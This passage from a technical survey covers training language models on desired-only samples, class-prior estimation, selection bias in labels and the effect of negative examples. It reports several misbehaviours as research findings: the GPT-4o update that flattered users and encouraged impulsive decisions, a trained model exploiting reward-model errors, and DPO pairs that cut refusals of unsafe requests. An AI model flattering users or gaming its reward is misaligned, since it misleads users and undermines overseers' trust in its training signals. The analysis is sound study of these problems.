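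In the main text they recommend a low estimate of the class prior as the safer error, but in the appendix they recommend a high one. The choice depends on whether a missed finding or a false alarm is worse, and the data do not show which is.

On real reports, they estimated α with best-bin estimation, separately for each of seven kinds of finding, such as a small effusion on the left side. They trained three models on each of two hospital data sets. In all six cases, the correction raised F1, a combined measure of missed and false findings, by 0.011 to 0.032 over plain DPO. Specificity fell in four of them, by up to 0.03. SFT on the original reports, which is closer to desired-only training, lowered sensitivity to the three conditions below that of the starting model every time. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, sensitivity on one data set fell from 0.816 to 0.658.

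Kobayashi and colleagues used a separate set of 500 X-rays, each read by five radiologists, to check whether the models reported findings that the original reports had missed. PU-DPO recovered more cases of atelectasis than DPO, but no more enlarged hearts. They attribute the lack of improvement there to a failure of SCAR. A statistical test on the images found that enlarged hearts mentioned in the reports differed from those left out (p = 0.016), but found no such difference for the other two conditions. The controlled test supports their explanation, because the correction helped with enlarged hearts when the deletions were random. They caution that 500 X-rays are too few to establish consistent improvements.

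Each PU-DPO update compares a constructed pair of reports, one that mentions a finding and one that doesn't, so these experiments test the correction rather than desired-only training. Applying the correction to SFT, which lacks this comparison, barely improved the model's preferences between the two versions, even though α was known. With 20% of mentions deleted, the Brier score (a squared error, so lower is better) was 0.238 before training, 0.231 after corrected SFT and 0.174 after PU-DPO.

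### A corrected loss for desired samples and reference outputs

The same correction can apply to a loss on desired samples and the reference model's outputs. Let r be the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), and replace the classifier's score with r + b(x), where b(x) is an offset that training learns for each prompt. The loss for a prompt is

−α(x) E₊[r + b(x)] + E_ref[−log σ(−r − b(x))].

At the minimum, σ(r + b(x)) equals P(desired|y), so r is the log-odds of acceptance minus b(x). By Bayes' rule, those odds are α p+/((1 − α)p−), which gives

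π ∝ π_ref (p+/p−)^(1/β).

DPO would reach this solution with desired samples as the chosen responses and truly undesired samples as the rejected ones. In principle, knowing α is therefore as good as having the rejected responses. If the reward equals the log-odds, the offset equals β log Z(x), the constant that cancels between the two responses in each DPO pair.

The toy case shows how much depends on α. With β = 1, the solutions are as follows.

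| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every output is undesired) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.636 | 0.364 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row, the limit as α approaches zero, is plain imitation, which is the target of SPIN-style methods when they mark all outputs as rejected. A larger α moves the model further towards responses that are more common among the desired samples than in the reference model's output. The desired samples and outputs are the same in every row, so the developer's choice of α determines how far the model goes beyond imitation.

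In practice, the loss would also need a floor like the one in the non-negative version, because the weight on a desired sample is now a constant α and doesn't shrink as the sample becomes more likely. Only the reference outputs limit how likely the model makes the sample, and a long demonstration will almost never appear among them.

Using a single α for all prompts would bring back the problem of comparing prompts. α is 0.2 for the toy prompt and 0.9 for the easier prompt from before, where reviewers always accept response D. If a developer has equally many demonstrations for each and uses the average α of 0.55, the estimated acceptance probabilities are 0.61 for D, 0.69 for B and 2.75 for A. B then scores higher than D, although reviewers accept B only a quarter of the time.

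Estimating α(x) separately for each prompt requires many desired samples and many outputs per prompt. Outputs are easy to generate, but most demonstration sets have only one desired sample per prompt, and best-bin estimation gave a wrong estimate in the toy case even with 50. Kobayashi and colleagues could pool thousands of X-rays because the same question, such as whether the heart is enlarged, applies to all of them. Open-ended prompts have no such common question. A developer could group them by difficulty, but would first need some measure of how often the model succeeds on each.

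For mathematics or code, an automatic checker can supply that measure. For other prompts, a person has to judge a sample of outputs. With 20 outputs and a true α of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.09, so the estimate could easily be 0.1 or 0.3. About 16 of those 20 outputs would be rejected responses, which the developer could use directly for training.

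## When the desired samples are a biased selection

The rankings, class-prior estimates and corrected losses described so far depend on SCAR, which gives every acceptable response the same chance of a label. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that this often fails, for instance when people choose which items to like online. They replace the single chance with a propensity, which can differ between responses:

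e(y) = P(label|y is acceptable).

If the reference model wrote the responses, the desired samples follow

p+(y) = e(y) P(desired|y) π_ref(y)/(share of outputs that get a label).

The ratio p+/π_ref is then proportional to e(y) P(desired|y), the response's visibility multiplied by its value. Without further assumptions, the data do not determine the two factors separately.

### Equally good, unequally visible

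Suppose reviewers would always accept both A and B, but users label 80% of the As and only 20% of the Bs. If 1,000 outputs include 100 As and 400 Bs, each response gets 80 labels. The desired samples are then half A and half B, as in the toy case. Under SCAR, that split implied that reviewers accept A four times as often as B. Here the fourfold difference comes entirely from how often users label each response, and collecting more labels would make the estimate of four more precise without correcting it.

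All four explanations below produce labels on 80% of the As, 20% of the Bs and none of the Cs.

| Explanation | A: accepted | A: propensity | B: accepted | B: propensity | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal propensities (SCAR) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Propensity rises with acceptance | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A and B equally good | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B better than A | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.48 |

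The earlier upper limit of 0.2 on α no longer holds. C could also be acceptable if users never label it, so α could be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.

If A and B are equally good, SFT on these samples gives A too much probability. Acceptable outputs are 20% A and 80% B, but the trained model produces the two equally often. If users label its outputs at the same rates and the developer repeats the procedure, A displaces B as it did under repeated filtering, although here reviewers like both equally. Using a small β with reference outputs as negatives amplifies the bias in the same way.

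The PU correction does not help. With α set to 0.2, the corrected loss removes B altogether, and with the true α of 0.5, the loss has no minimum. So even a developer who measured α accurately by having people judge outputs could not use that value in this loss.

The desired-only loss with a very large β happens to give the right answer, 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, because it restores the reference model's proportions. If the SCAR row were correct instead, the same β would erase a real preference for A.

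### Propensities that depend on known features

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) proposed a weaker assumption than SCAR, called "selected at random" (SAR). Under SAR, an example's chance of being labeled may depend on its recorded features, such as topic or length, but examples with the same features have the same chance.

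If the developer knows the propensities, they can correct the bias by weighting each label by 1/e(y), which is 1.25 for A and 5 for B. The 80 labelled As then count as 100 and the 80 labelled Bs as 400, so weighted SFT gives A and B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. *PUe* (2026) shows that these weights add up, on average, to the total number of positives. Here the total is 500 out of 1,000 outputs, so the developer can also work out α. To train a classifier, Bekker and colleagues count each labelled B as five positives and minus four negatives, which cancels the four good Bs that nobody labelled.

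Underestimating a propensity biases the loss more than overestimating it by the same factor. The bias that a positive example adds to the loss is proportional to 1 − e/ê, where e is the true propensity and ê is the estimate. For B, whose true propensity is 0.2, an estimate of 0.4 gives 0.5 and an estimate of 0.1 gives −1, so an estimate that is half the true value produces twice as much bias as one that is double it.

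When the propensities are unknown, the developer can split the data into groups within which the propensity is constant and apply SCAR methods to each group. Kobayashi and colleagues did this by grouping X-ray findings by type, location and severity. The approach fails if the chance of a label also depends on something the groups leave out. For example, intensive-care reports sometimes omit an enlarged heart when a doctor ordered the X-ray to check the position of a device. This may be why the correction did not help with enlarged hearts.

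Grouping can also remove a real preference. Suppose A is short, B and C are long, and the developer assumes that propensity depends only on length. Among long responses, users label a fifth of the Bs and no Cs, so B is better than C whatever the propensity. Comparing A with B requires a class prior for each group. The usual irreducibility assumption implies that the best response in each group is always acceptable, which makes A and B equally good. But if users prefer short answers, the SCAR row is correct, and the method has treated their preference as a bias. The developer has to judge whether brevity makes an answer better or only more noticeable, because the data can't settle it.

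Low propensities also increase the amount of data needed, and if users never label a good response, no weight can recover it. In *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption*, Coudray, Keribin and colleagues (2022) study the case in which the learner knows the propensity of each labelled example and no propensity is below some minimum e_m. Their bound on a classifier's excess error shrinks as n × e_m grows, where n is the number of examples, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Matching the guarantee for fully labelled data therefore takes about 1/e_m times as many examples. This is five times as many in the toy case. For heart reactions, which appear on about 0.1% of messages, it is roughly a thousand times or more if most messages are acceptable.

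### Better responses that are also more visible

Another assumption requires no knowledge of the propensities. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias* (Kato, Teshima and Honda, 2019) assumes that of any two examples, the one more likely to be positive is also more likely to carry a label. Sorting responses by p+/π_ref then sorts them by acceptance, even though the ratios are distorted. The assumption rules out the last two rows of the table, so A must be better than B. Such a link may be realistic, since Coudray and colleagues point out that positives that are hard to classify tend to have low propensities.

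A correct ranking is enough to choose the better of two responses, but training also depends on the size of the difference. In the second row of the table, propensity is proportional to acceptance, so the label rate is proportional to the square of the acceptance rate. One round of SFT on these labels therefore has the same effect as two rounds on unbiased labels. The model moves towards better responses but loses more variety than the developer intended.

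### Filtered outputs

These assumptions are easiest to check when the developer designed the selection. If an automatic checker passes every correct answer and the developer keeps all of them or a random subset, SCAR holds by construction. If the checker recognizes only one answer format, correct answers in other formats have a propensity of zero. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as an implicit reward because it shifts the training data towards whatever the filter selects, including its mistakes.

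Keeping only the best of several outputs creates very unequal propensities. An answer that a reward model ranks above 90% of outputs has a 0.9^9 = 0.39 probability of outranking nine random others, while a median answer has a probability of 0.5^9 = 0.002. The first is therefore about 200 times as likely to be kept, even if people would accept both. The ordering assumption holds for the reward model's own ranking, but it holds for people's judgements only where that ranking matches them. The developer can calculate these propensities and reweight the samples, but a median answer would need a weight of 512, so the few such answers that happened to be kept would dominate training.

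### Approval clicks

The developer has much less control when the samples come from clicks. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (Kato, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into two steps, in which a user first sees an item and then responds to it. A developer can log what users saw, which makes SAR plausible for the first step. The second step depends on the user's mood, habits and strength of feeling. The ordering assumption is reasonable when users click because they are delighted, but it fails for justified refusals.

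Recording disapproval as well does not solve the problem. Suppose 1% of messages get a thumbs-up and 2% get a thumbs-down. Half of the messages could be good, with response rates of 2% from satisfied users and 4% from dissatisfied ones, or 90% could be good, with response rates of 1.1% and 20%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. Dissatisfied users would have to be about nine and a half times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones to produce that gap.

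They also simulated biased ratings on a public data set, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. Across a range of bias strengths, the raw average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models with only weak assumptions about response rates were still wrong by 22 to 33 points, while a model with prior information about those rates was wrong by 4 to 13. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that operators can get this information from the feedback channel. But the channel shows only how many ratings arrive, and converting that into a response rate requires some idea of how many users were satisfied.

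Users may also approve of responses that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) classified more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude by "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs or lead the user to hand value judgements or personal decisions over to the model. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, and this held across topics. In a separate sample, some users later regretted sending personal messages the model had written.

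Sharma and colleagues caution that ratings apply to whole conversations and that rated conversations differ from ordinary traffic, so the result does not show what users in general prefer. But if "desired" means what a user would endorse on reflection, the result is evidence against the ordering assumption for clicks, because some worse responses get more approval.

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how such a bias can affect training. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favour agreeable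 answers.

The training included disapproval data, and the ratings were only one of several suspected causes, but the case shows that having such data is not enough to prevent the bias. The company's trials with small groups of users also missed the problem. Their results looked positive, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. These trials also rely on measures such as thumbs ratings, and an evaluation that uses the same kind of feedback as the training can share its bias.

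### Samples written by someone else

Demonstrations partly fit the SAR assumption, because the developer decides how many to commission on each topic and can reweight the topics. The ordering assumption is plausible if writers try to give the best answer they can, and less so if the best answer takes hours to write. But demonstrations have a further problem, which is that the reference model didn't write them. If p_writer is the distribution of what the writers tend to write, then

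p+(y)/π_ref(y) is proportional to e(y) P(desired|y) × p_writer(y)/π_ref(y).

The last factor measures authorship, including vocabulary, length, formatting and every other habit that distinguishes the writers from the model. It can easily outweigh the other factors. Suppose a response contains 50 words that the writers are each 20% more likely to choose than the reference model is. Those words multiply the ratio by 1.2^50, or about 9,100. By comparison, raising the rate at which reviewers accept a response from 10% to 90% multiplies it by 9. In a DPO pair with two responses by the same author, the authorship factors largely cancel.

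The log-ratio is sensitive to wording even when training does use pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones, which instead compute a score from the network's internal representation, after training both on the same preference pairs. The implicit models usually ranked paraphrased or translated test responses less accurately than the explicit ones. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit models did about as well or better. According to the paper's analysis, wording matters so much because raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of another with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it.

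Razin and colleagues also tested the rival explanation that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. When the task was to find a route that visits every point in a graph once, their implicit model recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time but could not produce any. As with SPIN's demonstrations, a good response could have a high implicit reward and still be unlikely to be generated.

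How much style matters depends on the purpose of the demonstrations. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes demonstrations that teach a model solutions it could not reliably produce from those that mainly reinforce a style or format. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), fine-tuning on policy briefs about scientific papers taught models concise, declarative phrasing, which is part of what makes a good brief. A comparison of outputs also suggests that the models adjusted length to each paper's complexity instead of copying the length of the examples. Learning a particular style is less desirable in general-purpose training. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning on one response style improved results on prompts in that style but generally made the model worse at following instructions in others.

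Removing the effect of authorship from the ratio requires data beyond the desired samples. Fine-tuning the reference model on those samples first would give it the writers' style, but π_ref would then approach p+ and every ratio would approach 1, which removes the information about value along with the style. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) allows the labelled positives to differ in any way from the positives in the target data, but it requires a second unlabelled set from the same source as the labelled ones. For demonstrations, this would mean collecting the writers' unselected drafts, good and bad. The method also assumes that negatives are alike in both sets, and bad human drafts probably don't resemble bad model outputs.

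Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, avoid the problem by not imitating the writer. They have a language model write a question that a web text answers, then sample several responses to it from the model being trained. A reward model scores the responses with the original text as a reference answer, and the best and worst become a DPO pair. Since the same model wrote both responses, the preference between them depends much less on who wrote them.

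With Mistral-7B-Instruct, this method gave a length-adjusted win rate of 35.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 26.6% for DPO on UltraFeedback prompts with the same reward model and no reference text. With a less thoroughly trained starting model, the gain was only two points. The method and the DPO baseline used different prompts, so the reference text may explain only part of the difference. But in a separate test on 202 pairs of responses, adding reference text raised the reward model's agreement with GPT-4 Turbo by an average of 8.45 percentage points. The method uses the human text as a standard for judging responses, and it trains the model on comparisons that include a rejected response.

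## What negative examples add in experiments

When a checker labels every output of the reference model, a developer can in principle learn everything in the rejected outputs from the accepted ones. As the earlier toy case showed, both kinds of label lead to the same best model. If negatives help in such an experiment, it must be because samples are limited or training is imperfect. This reasoning does not apply to desired samples from another source, because they can be worse than what the model already writes.

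*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on simple choice problems, synthetic language tasks and two chat data sets. Methods that lower the likelihood of some responses, or that train on fresh samples from the model, generally beat methods that only raise the likelihood of good responses in a fixed data set. The advantage mattered most when the reference model rarely wrote the best responses. When it wrote them often, SFT-style training could be enough. Later experiments have separated the effects of good and bad samples more cleanly.

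### Correct answers only and wrong answers only

Mathematics gives a clean test because a program can check every final answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on 7,500 problems. They sampled eight answers to each problem from the current model. One run updated the model only on correct answers and another only on wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like PPO, uses both correct and wrong answers.

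| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

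The wrong-only model came within a point of PPO on MATH without training on any correct answers. The correct-only model improved a lot with one attempt per problem, but with 256 it solved fewer MATH problems than the untrained model. The ten-point gap on AIME is only three problems, because the test has 30. With Qwen3-4B, correct-only training gave no improvement, while wrong-only training reached 94.0% on MATH in one attempt, about the same as GRPO.

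Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how a single update moves probability between tokens. As in NPO, penalizing a wrong token shifts its probability mainly to the alternatives the model already favours, whereas rewarding a correct token takes probability from every alternative, including other correct ones.

That is right for single updates, but the two objectives are the same on average. The correct-only objective maximizes the probability of a correct answer, and the wrong-only objective minimizes the probability of a wrong one. These probabilities sum to one, so the exact gradients are identical, apart from adjustments such as averaging over an answer's length. If A and B in the toy case are correct and C is wrong, the average first update changes their scores in the proportions 0.05, 0.20 and −0.25 under either objective.

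The difference must then come from sampling and from how the training algorithm uses the samples. Wrong-only training raises A's score whenever C is sampled. Eight samples will miss A 43% of the time, and correct-only training on B then lowers A's score even though A is correct. This makes A less likely to appear in the next batch, where the same thing can happen again. If this is the main cause of the lost variety, sampling more answers per problem should narrow the gap.

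When models trained only on wrong answers, performance declined noticeably after several hundred updates. This did not happen when Zhu and colleagues kept the correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight. Training only on wrong answers also relies on the model already being able to produce good alternatives, and the experiments used only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics.

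The training software normally subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward. Zhu and colleagues had to switch this off because, as with the average-label baseline described earlier, it would have left nothing to learn from when every label was the same.

### Negative-aware Fine-Tuning

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, use the mixture identity from PU learning to train on wrong answers with a supervised loss. In Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), the model generates several answers to a question, and a checker labels all of them. The share of correct answers estimates α(x), the quantity that desired samples alone could not supply. The identity then gives the distribution of wrong answers:

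p− = (π_ref − α p+)/(1 − α).

NFT puts the model being trained, π, in place of p+. The right-hand side then becomes a model of the wrong answers, although no second network exists. For a correct answer the loss is −log(π/π_ref), which has the same gradient as SFT. For a wrong answer it is

−log[(1 − α π/π_ref)/(1 − α)].

In the toy case with α = 0.2, rejected outputs are 37.5% B and 62.5% C. The formula gives those shares only when the model π is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is p+. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that training on wrong answers alone has p+ as its optimum if data and model capacity are unlimited. SFT on the correct answers has the same optimum, so the theory again predicts no difference between the two methods in the limit.

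Chen and colleagues compared NFT with rejection fine-tuning, which runs SFT on the correct answers and discards the rest. Both methods used the same questions and about 5,000 updates. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Correct answers only (rejection fine-tuning) | 48.3 | 52.8 |
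| Correct and wrong answers (NFT) | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| Correct and wrong answers (DAPO) | 51.2 | 59.9 |

Correct answers alone account for 83% of NFT's gain on the 7B model and 78% on the 32B model. Adding wrong answers provides the rest, and it helps particularly on hard problems. On AIME 2025, the 32B model scored 19.1 with correct answers only and 31.5 with both. But the 7B model did slightly better on AIME 2024 without the wrong answers (33.7 against 32.0). As in Zhu and colleagues' runs, training on correct answers alone made the model's output less varied over time.

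The penalty on wrong answers also needed a limit. The loss for a wrong answer grows without bound as π/π_ref approaches 1/α, and allowing very large penalties lowered the scores.

In both studies, a checker had already identified the wrong answers, and the correct-only run discarded them. The results therefore show how much a developer loses by discarding negatives. A developer who has only demonstrations has neither the wrong answers nor the checker, and cannot measure α(x).

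### Accepted and rejected data in robotics and chat

The largest reported benefit from negative examples comes from a robot-stacking task. Abdolmaleki and colleagues, whose PMPO method has separate loss terms for accepted and rejected samples, started with 140,000 recorded episodes. They trained a value function on all of them to predict future reward, then used it to mark the steps of the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. Behaviour cloning, the robotics counterpart of SFT, imitated all 140,000 episodes, good or bad.

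| Data used | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on everything | 24 |
| Accepted steps | 27 |
| Accepted steps and behaviour cloning | 26 |
| Rejected steps and behaviour cloning | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Cloning copies both good and bad behaviour, and the rejected steps identify the bad behaviour to remove. The accepted steps could not do this because they were few, and adding them to the training data left the bad episodes in place.

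Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the data set to make the effect strong, and that the effect might be weaker in more natural settings. They also did not test an obvious alternative, which was to use the value function to mark the other 100,000 episodes too and imitate the accepted steps from all 140,000. This might have closed much of the gap between 27 and 77.

Their language-model test gave less one-sided results. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, wrote four responses to each of 500,000 prompts. A reward model ranked them, and training treated the top two as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. Training on accepted responses alone raised the reward steadily, but training on both kinds raised it faster. GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original on held-out prompts. Partway through training, however, GPT-4 began to rate the model trained on both kinds less favorably, because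 that model had started to exploit errors in the reward model. It did so sooner than the others.

PMPO also worked with rejected responses alone, but only with a strong KL penalty, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained on wrong answers without one. The difference in their losses probably explains this. PMPO lowers the log-probability of a rejected sample, which has no lower bound, while Zhu and colleagues lower the probability itself, so the gradient shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

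### Better desired samples or a better contrast

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most for DPO on chat data. Starting from the same Tülu 3 model as in their online DPO test, they varied the quality of either the chosen or the rejected responses. When they held the quality gap between the two roughly constant, better chosen responses raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another. When they kept the chosen responses identical and widened the gap by changing the rejected ones, the win rate rose by 1.4 and 0.8 points.

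Every run in those comparisons used rejected responses, so the comparisons measure how much the quality of those responses matters. Comparing Pan and colleagues' DPO runs on UltraFeedback with their SFT run on the same chosen responses shows the effect of having rejected responses at all. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
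|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best response | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best over second best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, second worst over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

On AlpacaEval, pairing the best response with the worst as a negative example improved on SFT by less than a point, while using the second best as the negative lowered the score by two points. Using the worst response raised scores by five points on TruthfulQA and three on IFEval, so testing only on AlpacaEval would miss most of the benefit of negative examples.

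The source of the rejected responses also mattered. When the trained model wrote the rejected responses for 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, while the average quality of the chosen responses stayed the same. The TruthfulQA score fell by about two points.

In the last row of the table, the chosen responses were the second worst of five, yet the AlpacaEval score still doubled. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) investigated such cases directly in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained Llama models on the rest. In another run, they used Llama 3.1 8B's own responses as the chosen ones and the 3B model's as the rejected ones. Scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

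| Model and data | Before | SFT on the better response | DPO on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, responses from weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, responses from weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The DPO gains are small, but SFT on the same chosen responses clearly did harm. Geng and colleagues ran a larger experiment with the same starting model as Pan and colleagues. They took chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, which scores about as well as the starting model, and rejected responses from the 1.5B version. Training on these pairs raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data, built with much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, raised it to 63.0. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised it to 59.3, although the 1.5B model itself scores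 only 45.8.

These results are consistent with Pan and colleagues' because the losses have different targets. SFT and the desired-only loss pull the model towards p+, so they help only if p+ is better than the model. The pairwise loss instead multiplies the reference model's probabilities by (p_chosen/p_rejected)^(1/β).

Suppose people want response A, and the reference model writes it 10% of the time, as in the toy case. A weak model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.04, 0.40 and 0.56, and a weaker one with probabilities 0.01, 0.40 and 0.59. SFT on the weak model's responses cuts the probability of A to 0.04. DPO with β = 1, using the weaker model's responses as negatives, raises it to 0.31. Both models' responses are worse than the reference model's own, but DPO raises A because the weak model writes it four times as often as the weaker one, while the ratios for B and C are about 1.

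Using the model's own outputs as negatives does not help here, because the ratio for A would be 0.04/0.1, which would push the model in the wrong direction. As a control, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the 3B model's responses to its own, and its average score fell from 63.9 to 63.2. SPIN and related methods therefore need demonstrations better than the model's own outputs, while Geng and colleagues' method needs only a second source that is worse than the first.

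Pan and colleagues' best responses were far better than their model's own, so imitation could provide most of the improvement on AlpacaEval. Their steady gains on AlpacaEval as the chosen responses improved still conflict somewhat with Geng and colleagues' finding that improving chosen responses beyond the starting model's level adds little. The choice of benchmark may explain part of the difference, since Pan and colleagues' GSM8K scores barely changed as the chosen responses improved.

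Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their result for logistic regression. The update follows the difference between the two teachers' parameters, which points towards the true parameters whenever one teacher is more accurate than the other. The teachers' remaining errors can mislead the student, but in high dimensions they rarely align with the student's own errors. The guarantee covers a limited amount of training, after which the student starts to learn the teachers' mistakes.

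Preference training does not always help, even when the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Two of the 21 pairings of Qwen models made the Tülu model worse. Both used the 72B model for the chosen responses and a 32B or 14B model for the rejected ones. All these responses were probably much better than the Tülu model's own, and both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely during training. SFT on the 72B model's responses improved the Tülu model.

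### Removing 99% of one kind of label

Guo and colleagues tested an imbalance between desired and undesired examples. They split about 170,000 pairs of AI assistant responses into separate desired and undesired examples, then discarded 99% of one kind. They used the binary version of their method to train Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, on the remaining data. An AI judge compared the trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the data set. The table shows win rates for different weights on the regularizer.

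| Labels discarded | Weight 2.5 | Weight 10 | Weight 17.5 | Weight 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of desired | 5.57 | 35.24 | 57.21 | 52.02 |
| 99% of undesired | 48.87 | 50.64 | 47.83 | 47.94 |

Losing most of the undesired labels lowered the win rate only slightly at the original settings, from 53.37% with the full data set to 48.87%, and the best weight raised it to 50.64%. Losing most of the desired labels at the original settings made the model repeat itself and produce meaningless text. KTO also did badly, with a win rate of 22.56%. Raising β by a factor of ten or a hundred did not fix the problem, but a heavier regularizer did, and it gave the highest win rate of all, 57.21%.

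The data set with few negatives was easier to train on, but the one with many negatives gave the better model after retuning. The second finding is less certain because the full-data score comes from a search over β, and tuning the regularizer there as well might have raised it. Neither case is desired-only training, since even the easier data set kept about 1,700 undesired responses, and the reweighting described earlier gave them as much total weight as all the desired ones.

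### Near misses, and good responses that become less likely

Some negative examples are much more informative than others. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found a critical phase of training in which each added negative example could raise accuracy ten times as much as an added positive one. It also found near misses especially useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning and uses them as negatives.

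The pairwise formula suggests why plausible mistakes make useful negative examples. The ratio p_chosen/p_rejected affects the model's behaviour only for responses the model might write. A near miss trains the model to distinguish between two such responses, whereas a nonsensical negative only trains it to avoid something it would never have written.

Pairs of similar responses carry a risk, however. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that when DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely, the lost probability can go to a response with the opposite meaning. They trained models with one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked for agreement or disagreement with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Llama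 3 8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

Razin and colleagues trace this to the model's internal representations of words. A DPO update moves the model along the difference between the representations of the two answers. "No" and "Never" both express negation, so it largely cancels in the difference, and what is left can point towards "Yes". For longer responses, they derive a similarity score from the model's hidden states, and pairs with high scores are the most likely to lower the probability of the preferred response.

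The same effect reduced refusals when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented the drop and worked better than adding an SFT term on the preferred responses. The desired-only loss cannot fail in quite this way, but it could still make refusals rarer on prompts outside the training data.

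Guo and colleagues observed a slower form of drift with ordinary DPO on Pythia-6.9B. Responses grew much longer during training, while the win rate fell. Response length and win rate both stayed stable when the researchers restored the full regularizer.

### What the scores leave out about values

A higher benchmark score after training on desired samples is weak evidence that the model learned what made them desirable. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 long reasoning responses with correct final answers, and separately on 19,000 responses to the same prompts with wrong final answers. The model trained on wrong answers beat the developer's instruction-tuned version by 31.67 points on AIME 2024, and trailed the model trained on correct answers by only 5–10%. Most of the improvement came from behaviors found in both sets, such as checking earlier steps and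 trying another approach. A model could likewise learn the tone and layout of considerate answers without learning which answers are considerate.

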